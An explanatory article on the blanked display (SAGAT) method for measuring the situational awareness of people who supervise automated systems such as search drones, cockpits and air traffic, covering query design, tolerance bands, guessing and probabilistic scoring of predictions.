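# Blanking displays to measure situational awareness in operators who supervise autonomous systems

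## What a blanked display test measures

A blanked display test measures how well a person understands a changing situation. Researchers pause a simulated mission, hide the displays, ask what is happening and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. Suppose an operator is supervising four search drones. Twelve minutes into the exercise, her screens go blank. A map appears that shows the search areas but no drones, and she has to mark each drone's position and say which will reach its search area next. She places three drones about right but puts the second well ahead of its true position and names it as the next to arrive. Its software has actually steered it around a restricted zone, and the fourth drone will arrive first.

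The detour was sensible, nothing has gone wrong in this mission, and a log of the flight would contain no error by the operator. But she doesn't know something she would need to know if the second drone failed. Researchers call the pause a freeze, each question a query, and the simulator's record the ground truth. A question about the future, such as which drone arrives next, is a projection query. Researchers hope to measure situational awareness (often written "situation awareness"), which is a person's perception of what matters in a changing situation, understanding of what it means, and projection of what comes next.

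### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

The operator in the example practices supervisory control, which means she sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes from time to time instead of steering them continuously. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five roles for this kind of operator: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome for the next round.

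How much an operator monitors depends on how much the machine does by itself. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, at step 6 it gives her a limited time to veto, and at step 10 it acts regardless of her input. They warn that supervision at step 10 becomes a vigilance task, and that people who only keep watch can grow complacent and make errors.

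An operator who supervises automation may lose track of what it is doing and then cope badly when it fails, which is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions. Low situational awareness accompanied slower decisions after the system failed, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operator kept. The results pointed mainly to the shift from active to passive processing as the cause. People tend to know more about a route they worked out themselves than one they were given. Complacency and poorer feedback are also plausible causes of such a loss.

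Some of the worst early cases came from airline cockpits. Older automation changed modes only when a pilot told it to. Sarter and Woods (1994) explain in *"How in the World Did I Ever Get into That Mode?"* that newer flight management systems also change modes when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep it out of an unsafe configuration. By their account of the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, this triggered a descent mode in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored preset altitude limits. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, list the 1992 Airbus crash at Strasbourg as a possible error of the same kind, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300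 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

### The three levels of awareness

Most of this literature uses the definition of situational awareness given by Mica Endsley, the human factors engineer who developed the standard blanked display procedure. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) describes it as perception of the elements in the environment "within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehension of their meaning (level 2), and projection of their status into the near future (level 3).

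In the drone mission, level 1 is noticing that the second drone has turned east and is no longer getting closer to the search area. Level 2 is understanding that the drone is healthy, that it turned to avoid the restricted zone, and that it has lost its lead. Level 3 is expecting the fourth drone to arrive first and the second a few minutes later. An operator can have level 1 without the other two, knowing all four drones' positions exactly but not what they imply for the schedule. Endsley adds that projection, level 3, usually requires a well-developed mental model of how the system behaves.

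Pilots arrived at nearly the same division without any theory. Sarter and Woods cite the researcher Earl Wiener for the three questions crews most often ask about a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

The definition rests on assumptions. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, point out that models of this kind place awareness inside one person's head, suppose that there is a true state of affairs for that person to know, and judge awareness against an expert or normative standard. A simulated drone mission easily satisfies the second assumption for positions, since the computer holds them all. The assumption is harder to satisfy for a query such as "which drone most needs your attention?", because someone has to decide the right answer.

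### Why researchers interrupt the mission and hide the displays

Endsley objects to the simpler method of inferring awareness from mission performance, because performance also depends on many other factors. A bad result may come from missing information, high workload, a poor decision or a slip in carrying it out, and these call for quite different remedies. Good results are also hard to interpret. An experienced operator may do well by following routine while knowing little about the present situation, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and a novice may understand the situation and still perform badly. Performance reveals even less about awareness in supervisory control, because the automation carries out most of the task, so four drones that fly themselves competently can complete a mission well even if the operator has stopped paying attention.

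Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots abort a takeoff in a flight simulator, and 65 percent were unaware that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines' thrust. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly. One of those four explained afterwards that he had been following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing, so a test of performance alone would have missed his lack of understanding.

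Researchers could also question operators after the mission, but people report past mental events poorly. Endsley argues that they tidy up and rationalize what they recall, and forget an early misperception once events have corrected it, so a questionnaire at the end reliably captures only their awareness at that point. In the example, the operator would see the fourth drone arrive first and might well come to believe she had expected it. The outcome also influences ratings given afterwards. Endsley cites a reanalysis of a missile evaluation from 1982 in which pilots' ratings of their own awareness closely followed how well they had performed.

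The remaining option is to ask during the mission. If the mission keeps running, the queries add a task for someone who may already be busy, and each one draws attention to whatever it mentions. Freezing the mission removes the competition for the operator's time, but the displays still need to be hidden. An operator who can see the map will read the drone's position off it, so her answer will depend on how legible the map is and how fast she finds things on it. With the screens blank, she can use only what she already knew.

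A blanked display test may also measure what the operator can work out when asked. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, separates momentary awareness, which a person has while events are under way, from reflective awareness, which she can put together given time to think. An expert who never registered where a drone was may still infer a good answer from its planned route and speed. Fracker thought that freezing the task to ask questions was less likely to confuse the two kinds of awareness than testing recall after the mission, but could still do so. Taylor and Selcon (1994), in *Situation in Mind*, raise the related worry that the reasoning is circular, because researchers assume that awareness involves memory, measure it by the accuracy of recall, and then treat good recall as a sign of good awareness.

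A blanked display test measures what an operator can report without her instruments just after an interruption. That knowledge is surely a large part of what the definition of situational awareness describes, but the test may understate the awareness of an operator who sensibly relies on the display for some details and knows where to find them.

### From the 1988 paper to the 1995 article

Researchers were already freezing simulations before the procedure had a settled form. In her chapter, Endsley credits Marshak and colleagues, who used the technique in 1987 to compare aircraft map displays, and her own reports from the same period at the aircraft maker Northrop. Others used less direct methods, such as removing an item from the display and timing how long the operator took to react. Endsley thought this misleading as well as disruptive, because a pilot who sees an aircraft vanish from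 the radar may suspect the equipment or wait a few sweeps for it to come back. Brain recordings could help establish whether a person had registered a signal, but not how she understood it.

Endsley (1988) presented her version in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*. Earlier freezes covered a few selected items, but SAGAT is "global". Researchers first analyse everything the operator needs to know and write queries for all three levels, then stop the simulation at random moments and blank the displays. Operators cannot prepare for a short list of queries, because a query may concern almost anything they would normally attend to. Wide coverage also helps researchers notice when a design improves awareness of one thing at the expense of another. In one of Endsley's evaluations, a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but reduced their awareness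 of range and azimuth (compass direction). Queries about altitude alone would have shown only the improvement.

It was still unclear whether people could report their awareness once the simulation had stopped, and whether the stop itself changed what they did next. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reviews the competing methods and presents two studies on these questions. Endsley's 1994 chapter describes a pair of studies on the same questions in detail. In the memory study, twelve former military fighter pilots flew fifteen simulated air battles in teams of six. The simulator froze once in each battle, at a random moment, and every pilot then answered all the queries in random order, so each query came up at many different delays across the study. If the answers had depended on short-term memory, errors should have risen after about thirty to sixty seconds.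 Endsley found no significant rise on any of the ten queries she could score, even after five or six minutes.

This is good evidence that pilots do not forget the answers within half a minute, but it covers only ten of the twenty-six queries. Eleven were excluded because the simulator had not kept the necessary data, and five more because only a subjective judgement could have scored them. The pilots were experts, and they worked on the queries for the whole pause, which may itself have kept the situation fresh in their memory. Fracker, who reviewed the same line of work, raised the possibility that pilots who still knew the answers after six minutes were reconstructing them from experience. The companion study compared battles with and without freezes and found no significant difference in kills or losses.

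Endsley's 1995 article appeared with a second one on theory. Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, credits the two with consolidating a decade of scattered research and traces how the concept of situational awareness has influenced training, error analysis and design. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, still find no single standard method for measuring awareness in tests of military systems, although such systems commonly have to maintain or improve their operators' awareness.

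The main rivals differ in what they take as evidence:

- In SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, researchers put queries during the task with the displays visible and time the responses.
- In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had to spare and their own understanding.
- Observer ratings rely on experts who watch the operator and score behaviour that suggests awareness.
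- Implicit performance measures rest on a staged event to which an aware operator ought to react.
- Eye tracking records where a person looks, though people can look straight at something without taking it in.

### One construct or several

Sarter and Woods doubted that situation awareness was a single thing to measure. They saw the term as just a label for a variety of cognitive processes, including the control of attention, mental simulation, and keeping track of several influences on an automated system at once. They argued that further work on the right definition would not be constructive, and that listing the most important contents of awareness would be futile because what a piece of data means depends on its context. They thought researchers should study the processes instead.

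Endsley replied in her 1995 theoretical article by distinguishing "situation awareness", the state of knowledge a person has at a given moment, from "situation assessment", the processes that lead to it. Taylor and Selcon draw the same distinction. On this view, it does not matter that attention, memory and simulation all contribute to the operator's belief about the second drone, because a researcher with the ground truth can check whether the belief is right however it was formed.

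This seems a sufficient defence of asking the questions, but it does not establish that the answers add up to one quantity. Endsley's results with a three-dimensional display are evidence against this, because awareness of altitude rose while awareness of range and azimuth fell, and a single total could have hidden both changes. She suggested that any standard for adequate awareness might better apply to each component separately, at different periods of the task. A wrong answer also does not reveal which process failed, which is what Sarter and Woods most wanted to know.

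They also objected to the queries themselves. Asking about the second drone tells the operator that it matters, and this hint may bring to mind knowledge that she would never have used unprompted. In their aborted takeoffs, 15 percent of the pilots who had not realized that the automatic throttle was in charge could describe the active settings correctly in the debriefing. These pilots had the knowledge but had not applied it when they needed it. Endsley's wide-ranging queries make it hard for an operator to guess in advance what to study, but each query still gives a hint when it is asked.

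## Deciding what to ask the operator

When a drone supervisor's screens go blank, a researcher could ask her hundreds of questions, but most of the answers would reveal little about how well she understands the mission. For example, she needs to know whether a drone has enough charge to get home, but not its serial number. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes how to identify the information an operator needs through a goal-directed task analysis. The analysis starts with the operator's goals, then works down to the decisions she must make to reach them and the information each decision requires. Researchers then turn that information into queries.

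### From goals to information

*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) gives a complete example for controllers who direct aircraft between airports. The researchers started with an existing list of the controllers' tasks and individually interviewed eight controllers who were working as instructors, for an hour and a half each. Each controller first watched a replay of one or two real incidents to prompt their memory, then explained their goals in a task, the decisions they had to make, and the information they used to make them. In a second session of the same length, the controllers corrected the outline the researchers had made from the first. Experts tend to summarize and overgeneralize when they describe their own work, so the researchers also compared the outlines with seven recorded simulations before sending a full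 draft to all eight controllers.

The finished outline has three main goals: avoiding conflicts, providing flight services, and handling disturbances such as bad weather or an emergency. One branch goes from avoiding conflicts to separating aircraft to assessing the separation of a particular pair. At that point the controller has a question she can answer: is the vertical separation large enough? She needs to know the vertical distance between the aircraft now and further along their routes, which she works out from each aircraft's altitude, its assigned altitude, and how fast it is climbing or descending. Altitude belongs to level 1 of situational awareness, present separation to level 2, and future separation to level 3.

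Endsley and Rodgers recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, whether or not their equipment supplied it. This matters when comparing two interfaces, because a list copied from the old display would favour that display. Endsley and Rodgers also left out fixed knowledge such as rules and procedures. By the same reasoning, questions for a drone operator would cover restricted zones that open and close during the mission, but not the boundaries of permanent ones, which belong in training.

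Similar lists exist for unmanned vehicles. Massie, Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions*, analysed the work of a shipboard operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles as they hunt for mines and watch for threats in a harbour. They started from diagrams of how the mission unfolds instead of a hierarchy of goals, and produced 135 requirements. Many would suit the search drones, such as whether a vehicle is on schedule, which other vehicle could take over its task, and which waypoints it may miss. Others cannot become queries because they describe what the display should do, such as sound an alert when a vehicle develops a fault. Researchers have written queries for robot interfaces since at least 2004, when Scholtz, Antonishek and Young developed a set for one.

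Sorting the information into levels takes some judgement. Massie and colleagues put uncertainty about a vehicle's location under projection, while Endsley and Rodgers put the accuracy of an aircraft's reported position under comprehension. A researcher who plans to report a separate score for each level should decide how to classify such items before collecting data.

### Nine queries for the drone supervisor

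Suppose interviews with experienced drone operators yield three goals. Each goal leads to a decision that requires information at all three levels.

| Goal | Decision | Level 1: perception | Level 2: comprehension | Level 3: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every area in time | Should I send one drone to help another? | Positions and headings | Which drones are behind schedule, and why | Which drone will arrive next, and when each will finish |
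| Bring every drone home | Should I recall this drone early? | Battery charge | Whether the charge covers the rest of the search and the flight back | When the charge will fall to the reserve |
| Stay in contact | Should I change this route? | Signal strength | Which drones are close to the edge of radio coverage | Which drones will lose contact |

This table could yield nine queries. The figures in the last column are illustrative and assume drones flying at 15 metres per second over search areas about two kilometres wide.

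| Level | Query | Answer format | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is each drone? | A labelled mark on a blank map | Within 500 metres, with a separate score for the label |
| 1 | Which way is each drone flying? | An arrow from each mark | Within 15 degrees |
| 1 | How much charge does each drone have? | A percentage | Within 10 percentage points |
| 2 | Is each drone ahead of schedule, on schedule or behind? | One of three options | The option that matches the log, where "on schedule" means within a minute of the plan |
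| 2 | Why is each drone on its present course? | Planned route, restricted zone, operator's command, fault, or "don't know" | The reason in the drone software's log |
| 2 | Which drones have too little charge to finish and return? | Any of the four, or "none" | A separate score for each drone, based on the simulator's estimate |
| 3 | Which drone will reach its search area next? | One of four | The first to arrive, or either of two that arrive within 15 seconds of each other |
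| 3 | In how many minutes will each drone finish its search? | A number | Within two minutes |
| 3 | Which drones will lose contact in the next five minutes? | Any of the four, or "none" | A separate score for each drone |

The operator from the opening example would do badly on the first, fourth and seventh queries, but she might do well on the third and sixth, because she could know a drone's charge without knowing that it had made a detour.

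### Marking a blank map first

The position query comes first because people tend to know a vehicle's position better than its name. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, turned their earlier analysis into a questionnaire and gave it to twenty controllers at the Atlanta control centre. The controllers watched replays without directing traffic, so their task is a fair stand-in for supervising automation. Each replay covered the ten minutes before a real error in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. It froze two minutes before the error and again as the error occurred. The controllers then received a map showing boundaries, airways and navigation aids but no aircraft. They marked every aircraft they knew of and filled in its details.

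On average, about 13 aircraft were present, and the controllers marked 67.1 percent of them. They gave the correct number from the call sign for only 38.4 percent of the aircraft they had marked, or roughly a quarter of all those present. They did better with the letters at the start of the call sign, which show the airline or type of operator, getting 74 to 80 percent correct. Endsley and Rodgers cite a 1991 study by Mogford and Tansley in which trainees who were actively controlling simulated traffic did better overall but also recalled position better than call sign, with 86 percent correct for position and 55 percent for call sign.

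Suppose a query reads "How much charge does drone 2 have?" The operator may know that the drone that turned east is running low but not remember that it is drone 2. Her wrong answer would then reflect her memory for names. If she marks the map first, later queries can refer to "this drone" by her mark. A separate score for the labels is still useful, because she needs a drone's name whenever she has to type or speak it in a command. Endsley and Rodgers linked poor memory for call sign numbers to real incidents in which a controller failed to notice that an instruction had been misheard or that the wrong aircraft had answered.

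Showing operators the true positions after they finish marking would spoil the later queries about schedule and arrival, because the map would reveal that the second drone had fallen behind. Without the true map, operators may answer the later queries about different maps, which might seem less fair.

Using the operator's own marks means that someone has to decide which vehicle each mark represents. Endsley and Rodgers assigned each mark to the nearest real aircraft. The marks were on average 9.6 miles from those aircraft, nearly double the five miles of horizontal separation that controllers have to keep between aircraft at similar altitudes. In crowded airspace, this rule probably assigned some marks to the wrong aircraft, along with the altitudes and headings that the controller had written beside them. Labels help to prevent this when there are only four drones. If the mark labeled as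 the second drone is close to the fourth drone's true position, the label shows that the operator misplaced the second drone rather than forgot it.

A drone supervisor also knows how many vehicles she has, so she will probably place all four even if she has lost track of one. Her mark for that vehicle will then have a large distance error, whereas a controller who has lost track of an aircraft often omits its mark.

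Having operators mark the map first can help explain a failure at a higher level of situational awareness. In eight of the fourteen scenarios, at least one of the four controllers watching did not report the dangerous pair at the moment of the error. In five of those eight, the controllers who missed the pair had also failed to mark at least one of the two aircraft. In the other three, they had marked both but had not seen the problem. A better alert about new arrivals might help in the first five scenarios, but in the other three, controllers would need help comparing aircraft they already know about.

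### Setting the tolerance bands

The tolerance band is the range around the true value within which an answer counts as correct. Its width should depend on the decision the operator uses the information to make. An operator who believes that a drone has 70 percent of its charge when it has 62 will make the same decisions as one who knows the exact figure, so a band of 10 points seems reasonable. A fixed band can still accept a dangerous mistake. If drones must turn back at 30 percent, an operator who answers 36 when the true charge is 28 is within the band but does not know that the drone must turn back. The level 2 query about which drones have too little charge is meant to catch this mistake.

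For anything that moves, the band also determines how old the operator's information can be and still count as correct. A drone flying at 15 metres per second takes about half a minute to cover 500 metres, so an operator who last checked it twenty seconds before the freeze can give the position she saw and still be within a 500-metre band. Endsley and Rodgers suspected that some of their controllers' position errors arose because aircraft moved on while the controllers were looking at others.

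The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 300 feet of the true altitude, 15 degrees of the true heading or 10 knots of the true speed. They chose these bands on operational grounds. Controllers were correct about altitude for 59.7 percent of the aircraft they had marked, heading for 48.4 percent and speed for 28.0 percent. Percentages for different items can be compared only if their bands are about equally strict, so these scores don't establish that controllers knew altitude best and speed worst. The average error in speed was 21.8 knots, and a band of 25 knots would have produced a much higher score from the same answers. This is a good reason to ask for a number or a mark wherever possible, since researchers can then report the size of the error as well as the percentage correct, and readers can see how much the score depends on the band.

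### Multiple choice and guessing

Multiple-choice queries are quick to answer and easy to score, but guesses are sometimes right. An operator has a one in four chance of guessing which of four drones will arrive next, but only a one in twelve chance of drawing a random arrow within 15 degrees of a drone's true heading. Endsley and Rodgers also asked controllers whether each aircraft was turning left, turning right or flying straight. The controllers were correct for 35.1 percent of aircraft, about what they would have scored by guessing. They may have known nothing about turns, or they may have often skipped the question, because Endsley and Rodgers counted missing answers as wrong. A "don't know" option would have separated controllers who knew they didn't know from those who were mistaken, and only the mistaken ones are likely to act on a false belief.

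Guessing is a bigger problem when one answer is nearly always right. Weather did not affect traffic in any of the fourteen scenarios, so a controller who always answered "no impact" would have had a perfect score on that query without looking at the weather. However, the controllers were wrong 39.3 percent of the time, which Endsley and Rodgers found perplexing. The query about losing contact has the same weakness if no drone ever loses contact. Writing missions in which the answer changes from one freeze to the next fixes this.

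Queries that ask for a list can also reward operators for listing too many items if wrong entries aren't scored. The controllers identified 86.2 percent of the aircraft pairs that had lost separation or were about to, by far their best result. But Endsley and Rodgers did not score the pairs that controllers listed by mistake, so a controller who listed every doubtful pair would not have lost any points. In the drone set, the operator therefore gets a score for every drone, including those she correctly leaves off her list.

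### Asking which places were occupied

A map query can also be multiple choice. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, put twenty drivers in a simulator of a partially automated car, which they had to monitor and be ready to take over. The car stopped at intersections to let others pass. While it waited, the researchers paused the simulation and removed the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, leaving the empty street on the screen with several regions outlined. The drivers had to name every region that had held a pedestrian and, on a separate image, every region that had held a vehicle. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100.

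This format is quick, and nobody has to match marks to road users. The size of each region replaces a tolerance band. But the outlines hint at where people might have been standing, which an empty map would not. Gao and colleagues also analysed only the regions that their chosen road users had occupied, so drivers were not penalised for naming an empty one.

Gao and colleagues tested whether drawing coloured boxes around road users made drivers more aware of them. Averaged over all road users, drivers were correct about 60 percent of those with boxes and 52 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect varied with the road user and the traffic. In light traffic, the boxes greatly improved awareness of a pedestrian crossing at the far side of the intersection (p < .0001) and also improved awareness of a car at the far right. In dense traffic, they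 reduced awareness of cars in the middle of the view. The researchers suggest that these cars were already conspicuous and that the boxes only added to a busy driver's load.

The study made sixteen comparisons, covering eight kinds of road user at two traffic densities, so about one could be expected to reach significance by chance. The result for the pedestrian is strong enough to remain convincing, but the results for the cars, all at p = .02, are less secure. The study still gives a good reason to record which vehicle each answer concerns, because an average for the whole scene would have suggested that the boxes made little difference.

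### Details that operators are right to ignore

An operator who cannot recall a detail has not always made a mistake. In *Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998) tested what controllers who were serving as instructors remembered about the aircraft in their airspace. An aircraft's importance affected their memory of its altitude and speed, but not of its position on the radar. Gronlund and colleagues proposed that controllers use position to judge which aircraft could become a problem. If so, a controller who cannot give the speed of an aircraft with nothing near it may have directed her attention well.

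The Atlanta results fit this explanation. Endsley and Rodgers found that as the number of aircraft rose, controllers marked a smaller share of them and knew less about the altitude, speed and heading of those they did mark. Their ability to identify pairs of aircraft with a separation problem, which mattered most, did not decline significantly.

Researchers should still ask the operator about some details. Endsley and Rodgers (1994) argue that a controller needs some awareness even of secondary matters, or she will not notice when one becomes urgent. They describe a near collision between two airliners in which the controller had recognized the possible conflict but then became preoccupied with secondary tasks. One pilot avoided the other aircraft at the last minute, in a manoeuvre that injured twenty-four people.

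The drone queries are meant to respect both points. The operator gives the battery charge as a number, then says whether it is enough. An operator who gets the number wrong but correctly judges whether the charge is enough has probably been monitoring the batteries sensibly, perhaps by watching for a warning colour, and researchers should not treat her like one who gets both wrong. If operators consistently miss a detail in trial runs and experts agree that they don't need it, researchers should drop the query about it.

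### Queries that give the answer away

"Why did the second drone leave its route?" is a bad query because it reveals that the second drone has left its route. The version in the table covers all four drones and includes the planned route among the possible reasons. "Which drones have too little charge?" would imply that at least one does, so it needs "none" as an option. One query can also reveal the answer to another. An operator who has just seen "restricted zone" in a list of reasons may remember the zone and move her mark for the second drone, so she should finish the map before she sees the list.

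A query can also change what the operator watches afterwards. If every freeze includes a query about charge and nothing else about the drones' condition, she will soon start memorizing charge levels and neglecting everything else, and her score will be a poor guide to how she normally works. SAGAT guards against this by covering a wide range of information. The nine drone queries call for more than thirty separate answers, which are too many to rehearse, and all of them concern things she needs for the job. Asking every query makes the freeze long, so researchers may ask only a random selection each time, as long as the operator cannot predict which queries will come up.

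The driving study used a much narrower set of questions. Gao and colleagues asked about the positions of pedestrians and vehicles at six intersections in each drive, and every driver completed two drives. To disguise the pattern, they added two stops per drive with unrelated questions, such as the colour of the traffic light, but they accept that this may not have fully removed the learning effect. A driver who had worked out the pattern could have deliberately noted everyone's position at each stop, which would make drivers in the simulator look more aware than drivers on the road. This matters less for the comparison between road users with and without boxes, since drivers could prepare equally for both.

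## Asking operators to predict mission progress

Suppose two operators mark all four drones correctly on the blank map, and both draw an arrow showing that the second drone has turned east. One thinks it will return to its search area after passing the restricted zone. The other thinks it has ended its search and is flying home. Both get the same score for perception, but a projection query would reveal that they expect different things. The operator who thinks the drone is flying home may send another to search an area that doesn't need one.

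Supervisors will probably need this knowledge more as vehicles do more of the work. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems to plan displays for future supervisors. They expect the job to shift from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring the goals, tasks and status of whole missions.

### The vehicle's plan, the environment and the mission

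Projection queries can cover three different subjects. "Which way will the second drone turn at the corner of the zone?" is about the vehicle's plan. The answer is already in the drone's software at the freeze and stays correct unless the software replans. "Will rain reach the northern area in the next ten minutes?" is about the environment, which neither the operator nor the drones control. "Will all four areas be searched by the deadline?" is about completing the mission, which depends on the plans, the environment and what the operator does next.

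An operator can be right about a mission's progress by accident. If she wrongly thinks that the second drone is flying home and that another is already on its way to replace it, she may still correctly predict an on-time finish. Separate queries would catch both mistakes. They also help designers decide what to display, because an operator who doesn't know the plan needs to see the planned route, while one who knows the plan but has missed the rain needs a better weather display.

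Mission queries may be the hardest to use. *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises* (Strater, Endsley and colleagues, 2001) describes 21 queries written for infantry officers leading a platoon through a simulated town. Two queries about the environment covered what the enemy would do in the next five minutes and what civilians would do. A mission query covered whether the squads could finish their tasks in time. The researchers left that query and seven others out of the experiment because of limits in the simulation or the missions.

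### When the operator changes the outcome

Suppose the operator predicts during the freeze that the second drone will finish late. When the mission resumes, she sends the fourth drone to help, and the search ends on time. A researcher who compares her answer with the log will mark it wrong, although she foresaw the delay and prevented it. The query may even have prompted her to act. Another operator who predicts no delay, then notices one ten minutes later and fixes it, will be marked correct.

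Clearer wording removes some of the confusion. An operator asked "When will the second drone finish?" has to guess whether to account for commands she plans to give. Researchers can prevent this by adding "if you give no more commands" to the question, but they still have to choose what to score her answer against.

Predictions can be scored against the log of the mission as it unfolded. This needs no extra software and uses what actually happened, but the log includes the operator's interventions. Discarding the cases in which she intervened would create a new bias, because she probably intervenes most when she expects trouble, so the easy cases would remain. The log also records only one of the outcomes that were possible at the freeze, so an unexpected gust can make a sensible prediction wrong.

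Some researchers avoid the first problem by giving participants no influence over events. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022), 340 people watched recorded videos of an automated car online. When a video froze, they chose from a list what would need their extra attention or intervention if the simulation resumed. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), participants corrected a robot's mistakes about passers-by, but their corrections did not affect the simulation. Removing participants' influence makes scoring easier, but people may think ahead less carefully when they cannot change the outcome.

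Researchers can save the simulation at the freeze and run a copy forward without the operator. This gives the right answer to a question about what will happen "if you give no more commands". They can also run many copies with different random events and count how often each outcome occurs. But the copy has to include the internal state of the drones' software as well as their positions, and it can't include people. In Strater and colleagues' study, people played the squad leaders and the commander, so no computer could have continued the missions faithfully. The method also makes little sense when the automation needs approval before it acts, because the mission would stall without an operator.

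**Expert judgement.** Strater and colleagues had the person playing the commander answer the same queries on paper during each halt, then scored the officers against his answers and the simulator's records. They needed his judgement partly because the simulation did not depict the enemy troops, although officers saw and heard the effects of the enemy's actions. But experts can be wrong about the future, and relying on one expert hides any disagreement between experts. An expert who knows the script may also mark down an officer who reasoned well from what could be seen at the time.

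For the drone mission, the software's planned route is the natural standard for scoring answers about the plan, and predicted finishing times are best checked by running a copy of the mission forward. Expert judgement is worth the effort mainly for queries about priorities, because those answers can't be scored from logs.

### How far ahead to ask

If a drone is 200 metres from its search area and flying at 15 metres per second, it will arrive in about 13 seconds. Anyone who knows its position and heading can predict that, so the query adds little information beyond the map. If the query asks about 40 minutes ahead, however, wind, faults and the operator's later decisions may affect the result more than anything she could know at the freeze.

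A sensible horizon is slightly longer than the time the operator needs to take useful action. If the fourth drone takes four minutes to reach the second drone's area, she needs to foresee a delay at least four minutes ahead to send help in time. Strater and colleagues used five minutes for both of their environment queries, whatever the stage of the mission. A query about the end of the mission gets a shorter horizon as the mission goes on, so operators may seem to become more aware only because the question gets easier.

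The horizon also affects how often each answer is correct. Few drones will lose contact in the next minute, but most might in the next hour. Researchers can run trial missions before the study and choose a horizon at which the correct answer varies from one freeze to the next. If they score against the log, they also need to keep the mission running after the last freeze until the horizon has passed.

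### The base-rate trap

As with the weather query in the Atlanta study, an operator can score well on predictions by always giving the usual answer. If 80 percent of drones finish on time, an operator who always answers "on time" scores 80 percent. An attentive operator who spots the late drones but raises a few false alarms could score the same or lower. Researchers should therefore report the score an operator would get by always giving the most common answer, and show separately how often operators were right about late drones and about punctual ones.

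Experimenters could also write missions in which half the drones are late. But operators who have learned in training that drones are usually on time would reasonably expect the same in the test, and they would lose marks for using their experience.

The results from Strater and colleagues show that people don't always fall back on the most common answer. In the defensive mission, the enemy did nothing most of the time, which the researchers thought made its next action much easier to predict. Yet the fourteen officers predicted enemy actions significantly worse there than in the assault mission. Someone who answered "nothing" at every halt would probably have done well, perhaps better than the officers. Officers told to defend a position may reasonably have expected an attack. The defensive mission always came after the assault, so the order may also have contributed to the difference.

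### Scoring the same predictions in three ways

Suppose a larger mission has five drones, and each should finish its search within 20 minutes of the freeze. The researcher runs a copy of the mission forward without intervention and finds that four drones finish on time. Two operators predict when each drone will finish if they give no more commands, and estimate the probability that it will finish on time. Operator A has not noticed the second drone's detour and repeats the original schedule, while Operator B has been watching the mission.

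| Drone | Actual finish (minutes) | A's prediction | A's probability of "on time" | B's prediction | B's probability of "on time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 0.8 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 0.8 | 23 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 19 | 18 | 0.8 | 21 | 0.4 |

If operators can only answer "on time" or "late", both get four out of five. A misses the late drone, and B wrongly expects the fifth drone to be late as well. The score doesn't show that B understands the mission much better.

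B predicted the times more accurately than A. If predictions within two minutes count as correct, A gets four right and B gets all five. B's prediction for the fifth drone was only two minutes off, but it fell on the wrong side of the deadline. A's prediction for the second drone was eight minutes off. The average error is 2.2 minutes for A and 0.8 for B.

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A averages 0.16 over the five drones, and B averages 0.086. An operator who was certain that every drone would be on time would average 0.20, which is worse than A, although both would answer "on time" for every drone.

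Operators cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating or hedging. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from chance, so better awareness cannot reduce it. A researcher who runs many copies of the simulated mission can estimate *q* from the share in which the event happens, then score operators on the first term alone so that bad luck doesn't count against them.

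Now suppose B acts on her forecast. When the fourth drone finishes its own search after the freeze, she sends it to help the second, which then finishes at 19 minutes. If the researcher scores her against what actually happened, her forecast of 0.2 for the second drone scores 0.64 instead of 0.04, and her average rises to 0.206. A does nothing, the second drone is late in her mission, and her average stays at 0.16, so B has the worse score even though she foresaw the problem and solved it.

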